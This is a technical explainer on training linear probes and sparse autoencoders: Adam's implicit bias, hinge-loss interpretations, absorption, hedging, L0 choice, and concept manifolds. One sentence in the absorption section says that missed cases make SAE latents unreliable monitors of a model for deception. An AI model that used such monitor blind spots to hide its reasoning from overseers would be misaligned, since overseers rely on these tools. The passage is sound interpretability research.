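Many researchers train probes with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. All the weights then move by similar amounts, even if their gradients differ greatly. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam's limit therefore maximizes the lowest training score relative to a different norm of w, the max norm, which is the largest absolute weight.

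In the 200-example dataset, this limit is (0.67, 0.67), at 45° instead of 56°. The max norm depends only on the largest weight, so the other weights can grow to the same size without increasing it. Adam thus tends to spread a concept over many neurons, whereas L1 concentrates it in a few. Adam's limit depends on the coordinates, as L1's does. If we rotated the axes so that the first pointed along the SVM's direction, Adam's limit would be the SVM's direction as well.

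The proof assumes that every step uses the whole training set, that the step size shrinks towards zero in a suitable way, and that Adam's stability constant ε is zero. In practice, ε is typically 10⁻⁸, and Adam adds it to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent, so it eventually converges to the L2 maximum-margin solution instead.

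Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, Adam starts to behave like gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to log²(1/ε). By then it has nearly reached the max-norm solution. Getting within a fixed distance of the best L2 margin takes far longer, with the number of steps growing as a power of 1/ε. In tests on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions, at ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83 per cent of the gap in L2 margin between the max-norm and L2 solutions remained when Adam's steps already closely resembled gradient descent.

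Batch size also affects the direction Adam finds. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, trained with Adam on one example at a time, with ε = 0. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam settled on a direction closer to the L2 maximum margin than to the max-norm one. They also constructed datasets on which it provably reaches the L2 solution. Ordinary gradient descent converges to the same direction for any batch size. A paper that describes its probes only as "unregularized" and trained with Adam therefore omits several choices that can affect the direction: the batch size, ε, the step sizes and the length of training.

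### Does the hinge loss have a probabilistic reading?

A logistic loss is minus the logarithm of a label's probability, which is why adding a penalty to it can amount to assuming a prior. The hinge loss can't be read in the same way, because label y would need a probability proportional to e^(−max(0, 1 − ys)), with the same constant of proportionality at every score s. The values of this expression for the two labels add up to 0.74 at s = 0 and 1.14 at s = 1, and their sum approaches 1 for very large scores, so no single constant can turn them into probabilities.

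Dividing by the sum at each score would produce proper probabilities, but it would change the loss, so the most probable w would no longer be the SVM solution. *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Sollich, 2002) avoids this with a model that draws w from a Gaussian prior and then generates activations and labels one by one. At each activation, the two label probabilities add up to at most 1. With the remaining probability, the model discards everything and starts again with a new w. Given a completed dataset, the most probable w is exactly the soft-margin SVM solution.

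Restarts are most likely for activations near the boundary, so completed datasets contain relatively few such activations. This amounts to assuming that the two classes are dense regions separated by a sparser gap. That may suit a concept such as whether a text is in French, but politeness comes in degrees, and many texts may fall in the middle. The effective prior on w also changes with the number of examples, which is odd because a prior should describe beliefs held before seeing the data.

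Another option is to use a "pseudo likelihood", which need not add up to 1. *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (2016) describes how Polson and Scott treat the hinge expression this way, which makes Bayesian computation convenient. The L2 part of an SVM can still express a Gaussian prior, but the hinge part is harder to defend as a description of how labels arise.

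### When every example is a support vector

In two dimensions, an SVM usually has only a few support vectors. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, nearly every example can become one. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that for Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, the change occurs at around

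d = 2n log n

where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. For activations with 4,096 entries, this gives about 350 examples. Slightly above that number, the exceptions are still rare. An approximation quoted by Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, implies that with 500 examples about 99.5 per cent would be support vectors, which is all but two or three.

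If every example is a support vector, every training score is exactly +1 or −1, and the SVM is the same as the least-squares fit with the smallest L2 norm. All the examples are then equally far from the boundary, so the SVM can't be said to rely on the borderline cases. Gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss also converges to this direction.

The SVM direction may also be close to the difference of means. In high dimensions, random activations are almost perpendicular to one another, so the SVM can adjust one example's score with little effect on the others, and the αᵢ are roughly equal. For equal-variance Gaussian data with random labels and equal class sizes, the cosine between the two directions is about √(1 − n/d), or 0.94 with 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions. A single unusual example has much less influence here than in the two-dimensional case.

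Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so their number of entries can overstate their effective dimension. One measure of effective dimension in these theorems is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If a single direction has 5 per cent of the total variance, this measure is at most 20, and the guarantee that every example becomes a support vector no longer applies. Every example may still become one, because the theorems' condition is sufficient but not necessary. Counting the support vectors of the fitted SVM shows whether this happened.

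A high count of support vectors also weakens the theoretical case for margins. Some classical theorems bound an SVM's error by the fraction of examples that are support vectors, but this bound is uninformative when the fraction is 1. In the same settings, bounds based on the margin never fall below a fixed constant, no matter how many examples there are. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) proves that an SVM can still be accurate on new data when every example is a support vector, but the proof relies on the structure of the data rather than on a large margin.

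### Comparisons in language models

There is little direct evidence on how much the margin matters in language models. Von Rütte and colleagues compared logistic probes, the difference of means and principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. Logistic probes were the most accurate at detecting appropriate responses, reaching about 90 per cent in the later layers of Llama-2-chat and 85 per cent in Mistral-instruct. Across concepts, though, the most accurate probes were not always the best for steering.

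In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) mainly compared ways of setting steering strength rather than different directions. They extracted directions for 11 tasks in four models using the difference of means, logistic regression and a method called the Recursive Feature Machine. For all three, adjusting the strength to the context worked better on average than keeping it fixed.

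Neither study included an SVM. The 2026 study used at most 200 labelled prompts per task to find a direction, while activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. With so few examples relative to entries, the equal-variance theory predicts that a hard-margin SVM would give the same solution as minimum-norm least squares. If real activations behaved this way, adding an SVM to the comparison would test the L2 norm again and reveal little about borderline examples.

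## Sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

A probe's weights are the same for every input, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a new code z for each token. The sparsity penalty therefore affects both which directions the SAE learns for its dictionary and which concepts it detects in a given text. Researchers have replaced the original L1 penalty several times, and reconstructions have improved, but it is less clear whether the latents have come closer to the model's own concepts.

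### Four ways to limit a code

An L1 penalty adds up the latents' activations, and an L0 penalty counts the active latents. TopK SAEs have no penalty term and keep the k largest activations for each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more than k latents and others fewer. With any of these methods, "the L0" of an SAE usually means its average number of active latents per token.

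Suppose that the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that two tokens contain concepts with the strengths shown in the top row. With λ = 0.2 for the two penalties and k = 2 for the two limits, the codes are:

| Method | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 |
| L1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| L0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
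| TopK | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.1, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a strong concept from token A and keeps a weak one in token B because it assumes that every token contains the same number of concepts. BatchTopK gives the same codes as L0 here. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that a limit on the number of active latents works like a penalty whose strength λ adjusts until the code meets the limit. TopK has a separate λ for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. BatchTopK's prior also treats the codes of different tokens as independent, although neighbouring words are usually related.

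### Shrinkage

L1 takes a fixed amount off every activation, as it does with a probe's weights, so the L1 row of the table understates the strengths. For a single concept of strength x, setting the derivative of (x − z)² + λz to zero gives

z = x − λ/2

With an L1 penalty weight of λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, one of strength 0.2 comes out as 0.1, and anything below 0.1 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage. No single rescaling of the code can undo it, because the strong concept needs a factor of 1.11 and the weak one a factor of 2. According to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024), L1 training can also leave the encoder and decoder with worse directions, which rescaling doesn't repair.

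An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its strength, so the loss is lowest when an active latent has its correct strength, x. Leaving the latent off adds x² to the reconstruction error instead. The latent should therefore fire whenever x is above √λ, which is about 0.45 for λ = 0.2.

Unlike L0, the L1 penalty can also be lowered just by rescaling. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. SAEs with an L1 penalty therefore usually keep each decoder vector at length 1.

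The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes separately whether a latent is on and how strongly it fires, and applies the L1 penalty only to the on/off part. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE for similar reconstruction quality. The ordinary SAEs had 50 per cent more latents, to compensate for the extra compute used to train the gated design.

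*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty. Its JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The threshold is hard to train because a small change in it usually has no effect on the loss for any given token, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens changes, because some activations are close to the threshold. The method estimates this change from activations within a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold then rises if activations near it reduce the error by less than the penalty λ, and falls if they reduce it by more.

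At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, more accurately than gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. Compared with gated SAEs, they also had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens, and these were harder to interpret. But such latents made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than both TopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B. But when the reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16.

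### Feature absorption

An SAE without shrinkage can still learn misleading latents, because some concepts imply others. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example that every pig is a mammal. Suppose "mammal" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "pig" adds (0, 1), so a token about a pig has activation (1, 1). As in the earlier example, a single merged latent, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs this activation as accurately as two separate latents. Its penalty is lower, at 1.41 instead of 2 under L1 and 1 instead of 2 under L0.

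TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but merging "mammal" into the "pig" latent lets another latent be active. The SAE still needs a "mammal" latent for cows and dogs, and this latent must stay off for pigs to avoid counting "mammal" twice, so it comes to represent "mammal, except pig".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the L1 penalty without increasing the error. In their proof, the merged decoder vector can have length 1.41, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. If decoder vectors have length 1, the penalty still falls, but by less.

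Absorption can leave the "mammal" latent's decoder vector at (1, 0), the correct direction, but it changes the encoder vector to (1, −1), which gives 1 for a cow and 0 for a pig. The latent therefore no longer detects mammals reliably. A researcher who checks only the texts on which it fires most strongly would see cows and dogs and miss the problem.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data with four perpendicular concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE merged those two and still recovered the other two.

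Absorption could also be partial. In a run where the general concept varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were present at full strength, and did not fire when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

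To look for absorption in language models, they tested whether SAE latents could identify a word's first letter, since the correct answer is known. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. A latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although a linear probe could detect the word's first letter and the model could spell it.

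A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the probe's direction. Of all the latents, it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing the probe's direction from its decoder vector eliminated that effect.

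They then counted such cases across all 26 letters. A case qualified if the probe was right, the usual latents for the letter did not activate, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is conservative because it misses partial absorption and absorption split across several latents. *SAEBench* later extended the measure to cover both.

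A latent's failure to activate is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. This is a serious problem for using a latent to monitor a model for deception, since the cases it misses may look arbitrary and don't show up in the most typical examples.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both concepts, and a dictionary that is too small has a different effect. Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and concept 1 occurs alone in 30 per cent of tokens and together with concept 2 in another 10 per cent. The concepts are perpendicular and have size 1, and the SAE reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto the latent's direction.

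If the latent's direction is (1, 0), it represents concept 1 alone and misses concept 2 in 10 per cent of tokens, so the average squared error is 0.10. The direction with the smallest error is (0.96, 0.29), which has an average squared error of 0.07. It is slightly worse when concept 1 occurs alone but much better when both concepts occur. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing of concepts hedging. In one of their trained examples, concept 1 fired on 25 per cent of inputs, and concept 2 on a fifth of those. The latent contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1, close to the ratio of 0.24 given by the same projection calculation.

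Reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty may not prevent it. In the example, the latent fires on the same tokens with or without the mixing. A strong L1 penalty did prevent hedging when the two concepts were correlated but each could occur alone, because a mixed latent would have fired more often. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative share of concept 2, and a stronger L1 penalty made no difference.

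Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption in wider ones. Hedging also changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so the latent's decoder vector is no longer the correct pattern.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts the new ones learned, they should lose those parts. The researchers compared the old latents with those of a copy trained on the same text without the new latents. The differences between the two sets aligned more with the new latents than with random directions at every width tested from 128 to 65,536, and the gap was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

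In one case, a new latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets. One would expect hedging in such a pair. The overall measure is less specific to hedging. Real latents tend to lie in directions in which activations vary a lot, so even without hedging, a change in one latent may point more towards another latent than towards a random direction.

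### When the L0 is too low

Even a wide enough dictionary can mix concepts if too few latents may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) argues that L0, the average number of latents that fire per input, has a correct value and that most SAEs fall below it. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving simpler codes and higher values giving more accurate reconstructions.

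Their smallest test used five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so that two were active on average. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each also contained a positive component of the concept correlated with them all.

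Training moved this SAE away from the correct dictionary, where it had started. The shares were negative when the correlations were −0.4, and there was no mixing when the correlations were zero. Mixing increased as L0 fell, and at an L0 below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true concepts.

A larger test had 50 concepts with random correlations, and 11 of them were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the concepts. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, especially those for common concepts. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed concepts, but many latents remained correct.

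Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then restricted the true dictionary to an L0 of 5 as well. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained, incorrect dictionary. At this L0, the true dictionary has to leave out about six active concepts per input. The incorrect dictionary's mixed latents can reconstruct some of what is missing, because each latent also includes part of the concepts that tend to occur with it.

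Gradually raising an SAE's L0 from 2 to 11 during training still left many latents wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 recovered the concepts.

They also proved that the problem is general under simplified conditions: perpendicular concepts, a TopK SAE whose encoder and decoder use the same vectors, and no added constants. Suppose that latent i fires while concept j is present but has no place in the code. Tilting latent i's direction slightly, from fᵢ to fᵢ + εfⱼ, changes the expected squared error by about

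−2ε × P × (average of mᵢmⱼ)

where P is the probability of this situation and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two concepts. On all other inputs the tilt costs an amount proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. Some tilt therefore always reduces the error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum.

In a numerical example from the proof, the SAE can use only one latent at a time. Concept 1 occurs alone in 40 per cent of inputs, and both concepts occur together in another 40 per cent. The expected error is 0.4 with the correct dictionary, but 0.154 if the first latent represents a 60:40 mixture of the two concepts. The SAE could reduce the error to zero by using its other latent for the sum of the two concepts, which would be a case of absorption.

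The theorem predicts that a latent will contain a positive share of any concept that co-occurs with its own, even if the two are uncorrelated. In the toy experiments, however, the trained SAEs mixed only correlated concepts, and negative correlations produced negative shares. This is probably because the theorem leaves out the decoder's constant d, which can supply the average amount of an omitted concept. With the constant, mixing helps only if a latent's firing predicts more or less of that concept than average. The hedging experiments support this explanation. With two independent concepts, a single latent learned its own concept correctly, and the constant contained 0.2 of the other concept, which occurred 20% of the time.

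### Why a better plot can mean a worse dictionary

Papers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the 50-concept test, this method would reject the true dictionary whenever the L0 was below 11. At an L0 of 5, for example, the true dictionary's error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the alternative.

The evidence for the advantages of gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK designs comes largely from such plots. They show that these SAEs describe activations more efficiently, which is useful for keeping errors small when a reconstruction replaces the original activation, for example. But they don't show that the latents are closer to the model's concepts. Nobody has a real model's true dictionary to compare with, so a design that describes activations efficiently by mixing concepts could look like an improvement.

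Too high an L0 can also be harmful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic experiment with 128 known concepts, in which the number present varied from input to input. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the concepts at k = 20 but only 23.4 per cent at k = 50.

### Does a real model have one correct L0?

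Since the true concepts of a language model are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the correct L0 using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors. If a concept has leaked into many latents, those latents overlap, which raises this average. For instance, if two latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same third concept and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine with each other is 0.09. In the 50-concept test, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs also settled at an L0 near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

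They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply once the L0 dropped below about 200. As an independent check, they trained classifiers on over 100 labelled tasks, allowing each classifier to use only a few latents. The classifiers performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many SAEs in public collections have an L0 below 100.

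This is good evidence that a very low L0 makes latents worse, but the evidence for a single correct value is weaker. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the similarity curve was almost flat over a long range of L0 above 200, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. The minimum had marked the correct L0 in the toy model, but because the curve was so flat here, the researchers used the bend before the sharp rise instead. They recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, rather than for finding an exact optimum.

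Their results also suggest that the best L0 can differ between latents. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they projected activations onto the decoder vectors, expecting latents that mix features to give a wider spread of values around zero. The spread was narrower at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group of large values had appeared. They suspect 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold, which may be why it did better than BatchTopK on the labelled tasks at high L0.

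The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. An SAE with only 25 latents, trained on the 50-concept data, had the lowest decoder similarity at an L0 of around 7.6, the average number of active concepts among the 25 most common. In a real model, the correct L0 therefore varies with the dictionary's width, and it also depends on what counts as a concept. A token about a pig contains two concepts if the list of concepts has separate entries for "mammal" and "pig", and one if it has a single entry for their sum.

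The best L0 can also depend on the task. In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the SAEs in the two studies differed in more than their L0. Within the absorption study, the best L0 also varied by letter, and the researchers warned against inferring a general optimum from their plots.

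Decoder similarity has another weakness as a sign of error. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that two overlapping directions do not interfere if their latents never fire together, and that some overlaps reflect real relationships between concepts, such as those among the days of the week. They propose multiplying the cosine similarity by how often both latents fire together and how strongly. If they are right, a correct dictionary could have higher decoder similarity than an incorrect one.

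The main warning does not depend on models having a single correct L0. The pressure to mix concepts arises whenever an active concept has no place in the code, which happens when a token contains more concepts than the SAE has room for.

### Attempts to repair the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by training several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In one version, the first 128 latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to 32,768. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "mammal" but none for "pig", its error increases when the "mammal" latent stays off for pigs.

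But the inner dictionaries are small, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging and absorption change an encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of "pig" to the "mammal" encoder, and absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary nearly cancelled both effects.

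In Gemma-2-2b, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on several tests, including classification from a few latents, and absorption stayed low. Putting more weight on the inner dictionaries gave better results on a test of removing misleading correlations, which the paper could not explain. The paper also shows that no single weight balances the two effects for every concept. The remedy therefore replaces an assumption about sparsity with an assumption about how much general concepts should count.

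Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training text instead of the penalty. They replaced 30 per cent of the tokens at random with "..." before running the language model, to break up habitual combinations of words. They applied this to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on two models and scored absorption on a scale where higher is better:

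| L0 | Pythia-160M, without → with masking | Gemma-2-2B, without → with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 90.8 → 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 97.4 → 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 99.0 → 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 |

Masking helped most at an L0 of 20, where absorption was worst, and made Gemma's scores slightly worse at 80 and 160. At an L0 of 20, it also improved classifiers trained on the latents by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma when Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Classifiers trained on the original activations still did better.

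Masking can weaken associations between neighbouring words, but it can't separate concepts that always occur in the same token, such as "short" and "starts with S". This may be one reason masking reduced absorption without eliminating it. In the unmasked SAEs, raising the L0 from 20 to 160 improved the absorption score by 11.3 points for Pythia and 8.4 for Gemma, considerably more than masking did at any setting. The study did not measure hedging, which Chanin and colleagues found to be strong in dictionaries of this width.

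Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to set the L0 automatically, adjusting it during training to minimize decoder similarity. They started with a high L0 and lowered it, since an SAE may not recover from an L0 that is too low. The method worked well on toy data but needed a lot of manual tuning in language models.

Another approach is to set targets for how often latents should fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in the synthetic experiment with 128 concepts, a method of this kind recovered every concept when its targets covered the true frequencies, but 3.9 per cent of them when the targets were wrong.

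## The shapes of concept that sparse autoencoders can find

A sparsity setting limits how many latents can be active at once. The encoder also limits the shape of the region in activation space where each latent can be active. If a concept occupies a region of a different shape, no single latent can match it, even if the SAE reconstructs activations well.

### Where a latent can be active

An SAE's encoder first computes a score for each latent, v = Ex + c, and then applies a function g to v to produce the code. Hindupur and colleagues showed that in common SAEs g is a projection, which returns the point nearest to v in a set of allowed codes. A ReLU SAE, the simplest design, allows every code without negative entries. A TopK SAE also requires that at most k entries be nonzero. The scores (2, 1.5, −1) therefore become (2, 1.5, 0) in a ReLU SAE and (2, 0, 0) in a TopK SAE with k = 1. JumpReLU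 combines two projections.

The set of allowed codes determines where each latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active wherever its own score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold only shifts that boundary. Either kind of latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it. A linear probe needs the same separation to classify the concept perfectly.

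In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its score is among the k largest. If the scores have no constant terms, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so only the activation's direction determines which latents are active. The region where a latent is active then consists of pyramids with their tips at the origin, and the latent can match a concept only if that concept differs from others in direction. Because k is the same for every token, a TopK SAE is also best suited to concepts that all need the same number of latents, and so have about the same number of dimensions.

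Hindupur and colleagues derive these conditions by requiring each latent to respond to exactly one concept. The conditions no longer follow if several latents may represent a concept together.

### A design based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to relax both conditions. Each of its latents has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The encoder multiplies the squared distance from the activation to each prototype by −β, where β is a learned scale, and returns the code nearest to the result whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0) for β = 1 and (1, 0, 0) for β = 10. Each latent is active only near its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

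One of four tests comparing SpaDE with the other designs used six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept, placed alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line separates an inner cluster from all the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both kinds, while SpaDE's best latent scored 1 on both. With enough active latents, the ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE models had similar reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors would not have shown the difference in F1 scores.

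Another test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, each with about the same total variance. A TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters, and nearly all of these SAEs explained more than 80 per cent of the variance in nearly every cluster.

The results were similar in trained networks. In a small transformer that had learned an artificial, English-like grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On activations from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten object classes and reached an F1 score of 1 for four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump). It also found latents for object parts, such as fins, snouts and church windows.

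SpaDE has its own assumptions, though. It works best when concepts are far apart in Euclidean distance, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that a strong sparsity setting can make its latents represent special cases instead of general concepts. They also focused on concepts that exclude one another, such as object classes, which should suit a method based on distances to prototypes.

A language model's activation usually contains several concepts at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard for prototypes. If each activation is the sum of one of seven day vectors and one of ten colour vectors, an ordinary SAE can rebuild all 70 combinations from 17 directions. But if the prototypes lie on the data, each one stands for a combination, such as Monday with red, and exact reconstruction can take 70 of them. Hindupur and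 colleagues proved that codes adding up to 1 can express any ordinary sparse code if one rescales the data and adds an all-zero dictionary vector. However, SpaDE's penalty pulls active prototypes towards the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with at least 84 per cent for five more common designs.

### A concept on a circle

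Some concepts vary continuously and don't form separate clusters. Suppose a model places times of the week on a circle of radius 1, so that Monday evening lies between Monday and Tuesday. For simplicity, the SAE's constants are zero.

If the SAE may use two latents at a time, three directions 120° apart rebuild every point on the circle exactly. Any point lies between two neighbouring directions, and a non-negative mixture of those two reaches it. If the SAE may use only one latent, it can choose only the nearest direction and a strength. With n evenly spaced directions, the worst error is then sin(180°/n):

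| Active latents allowed | Directions | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.13 |

With one active latent and seven directions, a researcher might report seven concepts, one for each day. With 24 directions, the same circle would seem to contain 24 concepts, each covering about seven hours. With two active latents and three directions, each latent would fire for two thirds of the week and be hard to name. The number of features an SAE finds therefore depends on its sparsity setting and dictionary size as well as on the model.

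Penalties also favour splitting the circle into more directions. When two latents reconstruct each point exactly, the average L1 norm of the code is 1.65 with three directions, 1.07 with seven and 1.01 with 24. With an L0 penalty of λ = 0.2, a second latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. With seven directions, a single latent leaves a squared error of at most 0.19, so only one latent fires for each point.

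*Priors in Time* proves a more general version of the one-latent case. Suppose activations lie on a smooth surface, and an SAE reconstructs each one accurately with no more active latents than the surface has dimensions. Some neighbouring points must then activate different sets of latents, so a small change in the concept can look like a switch from one concept to another.

### Curved concepts in a language model

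Bhalla and colleagues call a shape like this circle a concept manifold, and they model an activation as the sum of one point from each of a few such shapes. An SAE captures a shape if a fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The group should have no more latents than the number of dimensions the shape spans, which is two for a circle. They describe two ways an SAE can fall short of this. In shattering, each latent covers its own region of the shape and rarely fires together with the others. In dilution, many latents cover each region, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the shape.

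They proved that capture is possible if the dictionary contains a suitable group and its vectors overlap little enough. For a circle, this means every pair of dictionary vectors must have a cosine between −⅓ and ⅓. But the proof uses an idealized encoder that allows negative codes. The three directions in the example rebuild the circle exactly with non-negative codes, but the theorem doesn't cover them because their cosines with one another are −½.

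In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues embedded 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, where k is the number of latents allowed to fire for each point. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was about 4. At lower k, the shapes shattered, and at higher k, many redundant latents fired for each point.

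They then studied nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, such as temperature, age, colour and day of the week. These shapes appear to affect the model's output. When they moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly.

None of the five SAE designs they analysed captured the shapes compactly. For each shape, the researchers added latents to a group one at a time and measured how much of the variance the group explained. Explained variance levelled off only when the group contained far more latents than the shape had dimensions, which suggests dilution. For the shape representing calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. The SAEs therefore preserved the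 shapes but spread each one over many partly redundant latents.

### Reading latents in groups

This result can also support a defence of SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must keep their geometry somewhere in its code. The mistake may then be reading one latent at a time. A circle's three directions together describe it completely, though no single one does.

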